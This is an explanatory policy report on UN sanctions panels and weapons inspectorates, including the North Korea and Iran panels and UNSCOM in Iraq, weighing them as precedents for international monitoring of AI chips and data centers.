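# UN sanctions panels and standing weapons inspectorates as models for monitoring AI chips and data centers

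## What sanctions panels and inspectorates are

UN sanctions panels and standing weapons inspectorates are international bodies that check whether states keep to limits on weapons and trade. A sanctions panel is a small team of experts that reports on breaches of sanctions under a UN Security Council mandate, which usually runs for a year at a time. A standing inspectorate is a permanent organization with its own staff and a legal right to inspect sites in its member states. The best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Advocates of international limits on advanced AI often cite the IAEA as a precedent for monitoring AI chips and data centers. Panels get less attention, although the Security Council can set one up faster and states concede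 far less to it.

### Panels and their end dates

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, such as arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans. A committee of all fifteen Council members administers each set of sanctions, and most committees have a panel that investigates for them. Revill, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes*, counted panels or monitoring teams in 11 of the 14 sanctions regimes then in force, and put their usual size at fewer than twelve people. LeBrun and Rigual (2016), in *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*, gave an average of five members.

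Panel members are independent consultants, not UN staff. According to the UN, the Secretary-General appointed the panel on North Korea in consultation with the sanctions committee, choosing specialists in fields such as missiles, customs, finance and shipping. The panel worked under the committee's direction. The consultation gives governments a good deal of power over who investigates. LeBrun and Rigual describe how an objection from a Council member or another state can put a candidate "on hold" and so block the appointment. A government that the panel might investigate can therefore have a say in its membership.

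A panel typically delivers a midterm and a final report to the committee, and both usually become public. It can recommend action, but taking it is up to the committee, the Council and individual governments, whose record is uneven. Revill and colleagues found that the Council added arms control measures for the Central African Republic after a panel warned about illicit small arms there. But between 2011 and 2013, the Council eased the embargo on Libya while the panel was repeatedly reporting that weapons were spreading. When LeBrun and Rigual asked panel experts to rate their working conditions, they rated governments' response to usable findings lowest. The 17 interviewees had all served on panels for African conflicts, so the result may not fully apply to nuclear cases, but the rules don't give a nuclear panel any more power to act.

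Many panels do travel. The experts on African conflicts did fieldwork, met officials of the governments under sanctions and relied heavily on UN peacekeepers already in the country, but they went only where a state consented to have them. The Council merely encouraged states to invite the North Korea panel to visit and to examine seized goods. In 2026 it used firmer language for its experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and "called on" all states to provide safe, unhindered access to people, documents and sites (UN, 2026). That is still weaker than "decides", the verb the Council usually uses for binding obligations. Experts interviewed by LeBrun and Rigual said one impediment to their investigations was that target governments kept them out of particular areas.

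When sanctions provide for physical inspection, governments do most of it. In the resolution that created the North Korea panel, the UN Security Council (2009) called on states to search suspicious cargo to and from that country in their own ports and airports.

### How renewal and the veto work

A panel ceases to exist when its mandate ends unless the Security Council votes to renew it. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN, *Vote and Majority Required*). Any permanent member can therefore defeat a resolution alone, a power called the veto. A permanent member that dislikes a text can still let it pass by abstaining.

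Under these rules, a permanent member can use its veto to preserve a measure that continues by default or to end one that needs renewal. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so lifting them takes a resolution that any permanent member can block. The panel that monitored them needed a new resolution every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the extension, with thirteen members voting in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

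A renewal can also fail without a veto, because it needs at least nine votes in favour. In May 2026, the Council extended the sanctions on South Sudan and the panel that monitors them with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions, much the same split as the year before (UN, 2026).

Even a panel that the Council renews loses part of its year to hiring. Recruitment can start only after the Council authorizes the panel, and the candidates must then be approved, but the end date does not move. LeBrun and Rigual found that this sometimes left seven or eight months for investigation.

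### Inspectorates and their treaties

States create a standing inspectorate by treaty, and it then continues without a vote to renew it. The IAEA has worked under its Statute since 1957, and the OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each has a conference of all member states, a smaller executive body that meets more often, and a secretariat of scientists, analysts and inspectors. The executive body is the 35-member Board of Governors at the IAEA and the 41-member Executive Council at the OPCW. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, regards this body as politically the most important of the three because it handles accusations against members.

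Member states pay for all this on a fixed scale. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board appoints a Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval, and the Director General appoints the staff. Staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty. Chip makers would presumably insist on the same secrecy rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of member states adopts the OPCW's budget, sets each state's contribution and appoints the Director-General. To weaken either body, a government therefore has to win votes on that body's budget or leadership.

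In daily work, an inspectorate differs from a panel mainly in its right of entry, which legally obliges a state to admit inspectors. The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves the material. The host state may send officials with the inspectors, provided that the officials do not delay them. These rights apply only where a state has accepted safeguards, the IAEA's measures for checking that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The state therefore consents once, in advance, and a later refusal is a breach of law. Findlay points out that the IAEA has never come close to using its full powers.

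On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows broader inspections. Any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state.

Inspectors report violations but do not pass judgment on states. At the IAEA, they report to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's assistance or suspend the state's rights as a member. The Board decides most questions by simple majority and no country has a veto, but its members vote as representatives of their governments. Findlay notes that India had long been lenient towards Iran but began voting against it in 2005, while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States.

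Only the Security Council can impose binding UN sanctions, so a permanent member can veto them whether a sanctions panel or an inspectorate found the violation. An inspectorate has an advantage only before the Council votes, because its inspectors can collect evidence and its board can declare a breach without facing a veto.

### Permanence and access are separate

Whether a body is permanent does not determine whether it gains access. The grid below gives one example of each combination.

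| | Inspectors could enter | Inspectors could not enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary body** | UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | UN panel on North Korea |
| **Permanent body** | IAEA in a cooperating state | OPCW's Syria attribution team before 2025 |

A right of entry need not come from a treaty. The Security Council imposed one on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, through commissions that it created for that one country and later abolished. In the opposite case, a permanent organization, the OPCW, sustained a team that the Syrian government would not let in. The team's task was attribution, which means finding who committed a violation as opposed to whether one occurred. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* recounts that OPCW members set up the team by majority vote in 2018, after a Russian veto had ended an earlier investigation under the Security Council.

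The columns describe what happened in practice, which can differ from what the law required. Syria, for example, had duties to the OPCW as a member. A body can also move to a different cell even if its founding treaty stays the same, since a state that admits IAEA inspectors one year may turn them away the next.

### Four tests

The comparison with AI uses four tests, because two properties are too few to judge a monitoring body. The first, *access*, is whether investigators can reach the sites, people and records they need, and whether the host is legally required to let them. An invitation to a single warehouse gives investigators some access, but only to a site the host chose.

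*Continuity* is whether a monitoring body can keep watch without a gap. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, kept through seals, cameras and visits, of where an item has been since they last verified it. If that record breaks, renewed access may not repair it, because inspectors cannot go back and observe the period they missed.

*Institutional memory* is what the organization itself knows, including its methods, its files and its experience of how people cheat. Panels are weak at keeping this knowledge. Experts can serve at most five consecutive years on one panel, and LeBrun and Rigual found that departing members passed little data to their successors. The IAEA, by contrast, set up special groups within its secretariat for Iraq and later for Iran, and Findlay credits them with techniques that strengthened the agency's inspections elsewhere.

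*Exposure to great-power pressure* is how easily a powerful state can stop the work, cut its funding or steer its findings. One permanent member of the Security Council can end a panel by vetoing its next renewal. Experts also told LeBrun and Rigual of interference in their investigations and reports, and of retaliation against colleagues for work the experts considered conscientious. An inspectorate is harder to shut down but is still exposed. In 2002 OPCW members removed the organization's first Director-General, José Bustani, a year into his second term, after a campaign by the United States. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled in his favour. Findlay concludes that a secretariat must avoid completely losing a major power's confidence, but he also notes that great powers rarely try to close such organizations down.

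### What AI monitoring would have to establish

An AI chip is a specialized processor, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), that carries out many calculations in parallel. Developers use large numbers of these chips to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal values using huge quantities of data, and then to run the trained models for users. The chips are kept in data centers, which are buildings or campuses that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Monitors would have to establish where the chips are and what they are being used for. A sales record is a reliable guide to a chip's location only until someone resells or moves the chip, and one person can carry a chip worth thousands of dollars. The same hardware can train a new model, run an old one or simulate the weather, and a customer abroad can rent it over the internet,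 so monitors could not determine its use from the address or the owner's name.

Monitors would probably start by checking a state's declaration, its formal statement of the materials, equipment and sites it holds. Even good checks cannot rule out undeclared sites, so monitors would also need a way to search for data centers missing from the declaration. A very large data center is hard to hide because of its size and power demand, but a smaller one can fit in an ordinary warehouse, and several of these together might hold enough chips to matter. The IAEA faced the same problem with nuclear material, and according to Findlay it did not fully take on the search for undeclared material until Iraq's secret program had exposed the weakness of its approach.

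## The UN panels on North Korea and Iran

The UN panel on North Korea investigated the country for almost fifteen years without ever entering it. The Security Council created the panel in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, and renewed it each spring until 2024. A similar panel on Iran worked from 2010 to 2016. It was formally restored when UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, but it had no members because the Council never agreed on whom to appoint.

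### The North Korea panel's working year

On 23 March 2023, the Security Council extended the North Korea panel's mandate for the last time, to 30 April 2024. The panel's eight members always included experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and South Korea, according to Crisis Group, a research organization that studies conflicts. Much of the trade under investigation ran through China and Russia, so two of the eight investigators came from countries that the findings could harm.

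The members' UN contracts required them to be impartial, but some were on loan from their governments. Wit (2024), in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, interviewed Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019. She was the American member but was not on loan from the US government, and she thought colleagues who were on loan found it harder to resist pressure from home. By her account, the problem got worse towards 2019. The United States tried to hire someone who had represented it on the sanctions committee, then China replaced its expert with an official who answered directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries followed.

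Most of the panel's evidence was public. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a Japanese member who later wrote a memoir, said he got ninety percent of his facts from open sources, according to 38 North's *Book Review* (2022). He found leads on company websites, Facebook and YouTube. Governments also gave the panel intelligence with the sensitive details removed. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from 2021 to 2023, describes this intelligence in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) as a starting point that the experts had to corroborate before publishing anything.

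The experts then wrote to governments and companies for information. The coordinator signed the letters and did not need every member's consent, although the panel later came under pressure to send fewer. Replies were often poor. When Furukawa investigated the Chinese contacts of KOMID, a North Korean arms trader, Beijing would not supply any photographs or passport numbers. A former member told NK Pro, in *How the UN Panel of Experts on the DPRK compares*, that the panel sent letters to North Korea's UN mission by courier to have proof of delivery, but the mission never acknowledged them.

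The experts could travel to other countries that agreed to receive them. Furukawa examined documents aboard a detained North Korean ship in Mexico and looked for a front company's office in Malaysia. He and a French colleague took apart a Soviet Scud missile at a museum in California to compare its parts with a seized cargo. But Kleine-Ahlbrandt pointed out to NK Pro that the countries most involved in violations had little reason to invite the panel.

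Before naming anyone in a report, the panel gave them a chance to explain or comply. It spent a long time on SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, because several North Korean banks under UN sanctions were still on its network. SWIFT would not remove them. Kleine-Ahlbrandt included the case in the panel's 2017 report, the press covered it, and SWIFT then cut off the banks. The panel had no power to order the cutoff and did not have to enter North Korea to bring it about.

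All eight experts on the North Korea panel had to agree before it could publish anything, and each report went first to the sanctions committee, known as the 1718 Committee. In the last cycle, the UN Panel of Experts (2023) gave the committee its midterm report in early August and sent it to the Security Council on 8 September. Its final report is dated 7 March 2024, and the 1718 Committee (2024) briefed UN members on it on 20 March. The committee's fifteen member governments also decided by consensus. Penton-Voak says the committee had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any panel recommendation about implementing the sanctions. Banks and insurers were much more willing to act, and used the names, ships and account details in the reports against sanctions evaders.

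### Closed containers and an open wreck

In its last report, the panel examined suspected arms shipments from North Korea to Russia. Two Russian cargo ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*, had carried containers from North Korea to Russian ports. Satellite images can show ships at a pier and containers on the quay, but not what is inside the containers. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), a review of the 615-page report, noted that there was no irrefutable direct evidence of what these containers held. To get it, someone would have had to open them at one of the ports, and the two governments that could have allowed this were the ones under suspicion. A panel tracing AI chips would have much the same problem if a data center's owner refused to let it in.

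The panel did examine a North Korean weapon used in Ukraine. At the Ukrainian government's invitation, three experts went to Kyiv from 17 to 19 April 2024 to inspect the wreckage of a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026) describes the inspection. Sue and Brewer were two of the three experts, so the article is not an independent check on their conclusions. The experts measured the rear of the engine at about 110 centimetres across, compared with about 92 for the most similar Russian missile, the Iskander-M. They counted 45 bolts around the nozzle and found a similar arrangement in North Korean television pictures of the factory. Some parts had Korean characters on them. Others carried the number 1120801, which probably stands for 1 August 2023 in the North Korean calendar.

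The visit also produced evidence about supply, which no satellite could have provided. Many of the electronic parts appeared to be foreign, and some dated from 2023 and 2024. At least two kinds of component looked like counterfeits, including capacitors marked "Rnboycan", apparently in imitation of the Japanese brand Rubycon.

Even so, the experts could not independently establish who had fired the missile or from where. They had only Ukraine's data on its trajectory, which indicated a launch from Russian territory. To confirm that, they would probably have needed access to launch sites or military records in Russia. They had also arrived more than three months after the strike. Conflict Armament Research, a private British group, had documented the wreck on 11 January, and by April a piece of the engine's rim visible in its pictures was gone.

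The panel had less than two weeks left when the experts reached Kyiv. They submitted their findings on 25 April. Normally the whole panel would have agreed on a version for its next public report, due in August or September, but there was no next report. The findings became public only because someone leaked them to the press. Russia's ambassador to the UN dismissed them as "made-to-order material" and pointed out that the three experts came from the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan.

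### Evidence that stayed out of the reports

The consensus rule gave each expert a veto over the text. Penton-Voak says that the Chinese and Russian experts used it to block individual investigations and to remove analysis that their governments would dislike. In August 2023 he called the panel's forthcoming report "fundamentally diluted". According to Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*, he granted that it still contained a wealth of detail on violations by companies and individuals. The panel could not address the larger finding that major states were not implementing the sanctions. Another former member complained to the Taipei Times (2024) that the reports often left out some of the most important pieces, and that an account of sanctions breaches that omitted China was not very accurate.

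Some of the cut material still appeared in the annexes, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt considers often the most interesting part. But Penton-Voak says governments grew less willing to share intelligence with the panel once Chinese and Russian objections kept the best of it from being published.

These accounts come from one side, since the former Chinese and Russian members declined to take part in NK Pro's interviews. But the members who did take part also criticize themselves. Furukawa once called three trusted colleagues to a confidential meeting on the roof of UN headquarters, excluding the Chinese and Russian members. He describes panel members generally as acting more like agents of their countries than employees of an international organization.

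Western governments applied pressure too. The SWIFT case dismayed them, according to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, and the United States disliked her 2019 section on aid groups struggling to get sanctions exemptions. Both findings were published, but Penton-Voak describes Chinese and Russian objections that kept other findings from being published.

The panel was also short of tools. Penton-Voak calls its computer systems obsolete and says they prevented even the most basic analysis. Another former member recalled tight limits on buying satellite images. The panel had only eight people, and former members told NK News that one vacancy threatened to weaken its work on North Korea's financial networks.

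### The first Iran panel

The first Iran panel had faced many of these problems earlier. It closed on 16 January 2016, when the nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers took effect. Its former members compared their experiences at a workshop that April, and Izewicz summarized them in *Lessons learned from the work of the UN Panel of Experts*.

Disputes in the Council blocked the panel's first report, in 2011. From then on its members balanced each draft carefully so that it would be published, and outsiders began to question their impartiality. The members did think that the prospect of political attacks made them more precise. They also had less freedom than the North Korea panel. Every member had to approve every letter, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt says greatly restricted the investigations. The panel also fell into the habit of reporting on Iranian missile launches only when a state requested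 it through the committee, where any one member could block the request.

Only one state flatly refused to meet the panel, but several others delayed so long that they effectively refused. The members thought they might have had the authority to name such states in their annual reports, but they did not dare to because they expected too little support from the committee.

Of the Iran panel's weaknesses, its lack of technical resources may matter most for monitoring AI chips. Iran often bought goods that fell just below the thresholds in export control lists but were still useful to its nuclear program. The panel sometimes needed a laboratory to assess a seized item but had no regular access to one. It also had no money for outside experts, so members relied on governments, personal connections and friendships. On financial questions, they sometimes turned to specialist banking groups on LinkedIn.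 Export controls on AI chips also use performance thresholds, so a panel on chips would need its own engineers and test equipment to avoid the same dependence.

The panel's reports also leaked. Afterward, some states asked it not to submit certain reports to the committee, even in confidence. Some of its unofficial contacts with governments, which had been its most useful source of information, broke down completely.

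### How both mandates ended

Russia vetoed the North Korea panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, eight days after the committee briefed UN members on the final report. The sponsors had already offered to make the panel less public. Their draft would have given the Security Council the midterm report in confidence and other UN members only an oral briefing (UN Security Council, 2024).

The United States and its allies accused Russia of trying to avoid scrutiny of its own dealings with North Korea. George Lopez, a former panel member, offers a broader, compatible explanation for the veto in USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* He says Russia presents UN sanctions as a tool of Western domination and has pressed this view harder since it came under heavy Western sanctions itself.

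The Iran panel's return began with the "snapback", a mechanism in resolution 2231, the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was not keeping its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. A resolution to extend the sanctions relief failed on 26 September, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions, the sanctions committee and its panel as back in force the next day.

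Restoring the panel required no new vote, but the committee had to approve its members by consensus. The Secretary-General proposed members, and in April 2026 China and Russia rejected them. The committee also had no chair. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the United States drafted the committee's regular report itself while it held the Council's presidency in March, and how China and Russia blocked it. The Council still held meetings on the subject, approved by eleven votes to two, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. In June Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime.

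The Iran panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and the United States drafted a one-year extension. On 17 September eleven Security Council members voted for it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The panel had never had any members. By then IAEA inspectors had also lost access to Iran's nuclear sites, so neither body could tell the Council what was happening there.

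Russia and China argue that there was nothing to renew because the three European states had no standing to trigger the snapback and did not follow the proper procedure. They say Resolution 2231 therefore expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, which ended all the sanctions and removed the Iranian nuclear issue from the Council's agenda. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, China's representative also said that the Council had never reached a consensus on the snapback.

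Western states reply that the trigger was valid and that the sanctions had returned three weeks before the expiry date. In their view, only the paragraphs of resolution 2231 that had suspended the sanctions have lapsed, and key provisions remain in force. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), France also said that the restored resolution 1929 legally required the Council to act on the panel's renewal.

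China's point about consensus is weak because the mechanism was designed to work without it. The objection to the Europeans' standing is more serious, because if it is right, the rest of the Russian and Chinese case follows. Most Council members and the UN Secretariat reject that objection, but the Council majority could not appoint any experts. China and Russia kept the panel empty for a year before they had to cast a public veto.

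The method may be spreading. According to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the US deputy ambassador told the Council that some members had also delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic. This is a serious problem for AI monitoring because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members, and either could keep a UN panel on AI chips from starting work.

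### Monitoring from outside the UN

Penton-Voak concluded from his two years as coordinator that monitoring of UN sanctions would work best outside the UN. He argues that governments that do not want the sanctions enforced should not have a decisive say in who monitors them. He proposes a body of trained investigators, hired for skill rather than nationality, who would probably not work on cases involving their own countries. The body would publish quarterly reports and extra ones on incidents as they happened, and it might be part of another international organization.

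He acknowledges that the body would lose the UN's authority and that nobody would have a duty to help it. He adds that it would need expensive lawyers, because UN status had largely protected the panel from lawsuits by the companies it named.

Kleine-Ahlbrandt took the opposite view, telling Wit that a body outside the UN would lack the credibility, legal authority and impartiality for such investigations. RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024) reports that Aaron Arnold, another former member, expected a legitimacy problem for the monitoring team that the United States and allied governments set up after the veto.

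The Kharkiv missile case supports Penton-Voak's argument on speed and publication. Conflict Armament Research reached the wreck three months before the panel did, later inspected three more missiles of the same type, and told the Security Council in June 2024 that it had "irrefutably" established their origin (ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine*). It had no Chinese or Russian colleagues who could cut its findings. But like the panel, it needed Ukraine's permission to see the debris.

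Losing legal authority would also matter less than it seems, at least with the worst offenders. Penton-Voak says that neither sanctions evaders nor the states that helped them ever gave a useful answer to the UN panel's letters in his time. The loss would matter more with countries that are not party to the dispute. For most UN members, the panel's reports were the only way to understand their detailed obligations under the sanctions. RUSI, a London defence institute, publishes its own evidence of North Korean smuggling, but its *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* concedes that many countries suspect such work of being Western propaganda and trusted the panel's reports far more. A port authority in one of those countries might let UN experts inspect a ship but turn away a private group.

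A monitoring team independent of China and Russia could also depend too heavily on Western governments. The SWIFT and humanitarian findings embarrassed those governments, and a team made up of their officials would have had little incentive to publish the findings. Penton-Voak's hired investigators might do better if their funders did not interfere. He accepts that monitoring is worthwhile only if governments act on it, and that Russia and China would still have no interest in enforcing the sanctions, wherever the monitors were based.

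## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2007

The UN inspectors in Iraq had stronger rights of entry than the IAEA or the OPCW, although they worked for temporary bodies. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General, who set up an Iraq Action Team. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which lasted until 2007.

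The Council did not give the nuclear task to the IAEA as an organization. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who first chaired UNSCOM, explains why in an article for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The agency's governing bodies were not suited to running coercive inspections, and the work would involve weapon designs, which were outside the agency's field and might leak. The Action Team therefore worked outside the IAEA's safeguards department. It uncovered several secret enrichment efforts that routine IAEA inspections had missed, which led the agency to strengthen its safeguards.

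### What the inspectors could do

In resolution 707, the UN Security Council (1991) demanded that Iraq give inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, equipment, records and vehicles. It later approved plans for long-term monitoring in resolution 715. UNSCOM's inspectors chose their own targets and decided which places, people and papers were relevant, whereas an OPCW challenge inspection starts only when another member asks for one.

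Most of the examples below come from two UNSCOM reports to the Council, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from June and its *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from October.

| Power | How UNSCOM used it |
|---|---|
| No-notice visits | A team living in Baghdad routinely inspected more than 30 missile facilities |
| Interviews | Iraqi engineers had to explain designs, tests and production |
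| Document searches | Inspectors examined production, quality control and inventory records |
| Overflights | American U-2 aircraft had flown 250 missions by May 1995, and a helicopter team 580 |
| Sampling | 19 air samplers ran at six chemical plants |
| Long-term monitoring | More than 40 cameras watched 16 missile facilities, and over 120 machines carried tamper-proof tags |

UNSCOM used the cameras and tags to monitor machines with both civilian and military uses, which makes the system a close precedent for monitoring AI chips. Its biological monitoring had to cover 79 sites, including breweries, dairies and university laboratories. The system caught violations. In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to stop using certain machines bought for prohibited rocket engines and to destroy five key pieces. The cameras showed staff still running the equipment. Ekéus reported this to the Council on 2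 July, and Iraq had destroyed the equipment by the end of the month.

When Iraq resisted, as it often did, the inspectors depended on the Security Council. In September 1991 Iraq refused to let a team leave a site with documents the inspectors had found, and they spent four days in the parking lot. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq let them go with the papers after the Council's president threatened enforcement action. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by the later commission, UNMOVIC, calls unity among the permanent members a prerequisite for effective inspections. It also says the power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections, because the Council imposed it on a country that had just lost a war. The United States and China could each veto a Council resolution that imposed such inspections on them.

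### How UNSCOM found the biological weapons program

For four years Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons program. It admitted only to a small military research project that had ten staff and had produced ten basic papers. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all the information it had and tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what it could account for. According to FAS, an American scientists' group, the review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam, a plant Iraq described as an animal feed factory, had made biological weapons.

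The best evidence concerned growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. In April 1995, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) set out UNSCOM's figures. An Iraqi state purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals need small packs because it spoils quickly once opened.

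UNSCOM could find only 22 of the 39 tonnes of growth media. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed both the media and the paperwork after the war. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had never resupplied the hospitals, although it still had plenty of the same media in good condition.

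Other evidence also suggested that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq had bought a spray dryer, supposedly for pesticides, whose output was better suited to biological weapons. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, but Iraq denied it. Al Hakam had costly air filters that a feed factory would not need, and when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of another building there, Iraq said that page was missing. UNSCOM told the Council there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons.

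Iraq wanted the oil embargo lifted, and a Security Council resolution had tied that to disarmament. In May 1995 Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to address the biological question if UNSCOM and the IAEA declared the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive program, but denied putting them into weapons.

On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, an Iraqi general directed Ekéus to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, the team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly on the nuclear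 program. Iraq also said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. UNSCOM later had the plant destroyed.

Iraq admitted the program five weeks before Kamel defected, so the defection cannot explain the first confession. The import evidence, a good part of which came from supplier governments, did much to bring that confession about. But without the defection, Iraq might have kept denying that it had filled any weapons.

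### What four years of access had missed

The 1995 disclosures also showed that the inspectors had got a lot wrong. In June UNSCOM had told the Council that it was confident of its overall picture of the chemical program. By October it could not rule out hidden stocks of the nerve agent VX. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed only 83, and used the false figure to hide its own production of missile engines.

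In a January 1999 assessment circulated by two ambassadors (Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*), UNSCOM stated that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years. UNSCOM had based favourable conclusions largely on Iraq's own declarations. Unlimited access was not enough, because inspectors still had to know where to look and how much there was to account for.

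Iraq made the counting harder by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991, although the resolution required inspectors to supervise the destruction. A panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, reviewed the inspection results for the Council. Its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), found that UNSCOM had still accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA saw no indication that Iraq still had nuclear weapons or any practical means of making the material for them. The panel concluded that "the bulk" of the prohibited programs was gone.

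### Espionage and the end of inspections

UNSCOM depended heavily on a few governments, which seconded and paid almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, lent it equipment and gave it intelligence. To find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors in 1996 and 1997 carried equipment that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. According to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, a new device in 1998 sent the intercepts straight to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of the material back to UNSCOM.

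UNSCOM knew about that operation. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, March 1999) described another, in which US intelligence had placed agents and equipment in inspection teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. American technicians hid antennas in equipment they ran for the inspectors and intercepted Iraqi military communications. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the information sought was unrelated to prohibited weapons. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

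Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it now had a good argument. The operation UNSCOM did know about was also damaging, because intercepting the communications of a leader's bodyguards can help an enemy overthrow him as well as find hidden weapons. Confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government (Gellman 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*).

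The press reports appeared only after the inspections had stopped. Support in the Council had weakened during 1998, and Iraq took advantage. In July an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, which would leave that many unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document from her. The Council demanded its return, as it had supported the team in the parking lot in 1991, but this time Iraq kept the document. In August Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had weapons or certify that it had disarmed.

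All the inspectors left on 16 December 1998, and American airstrikes made further work impossible. Inspectors did not return for almost four years. The reports of spying made it much harder to send the same organization back.

### What UNMOVIC changed

UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's legal rights but had a different relationship with governments. Its organizational plan, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), made most of the staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. The Amorim panel had recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. UNMOVIC trained its inspectors for several weeks, while UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of training and the others none. UNMOVIC also kept a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could call up at short notice.

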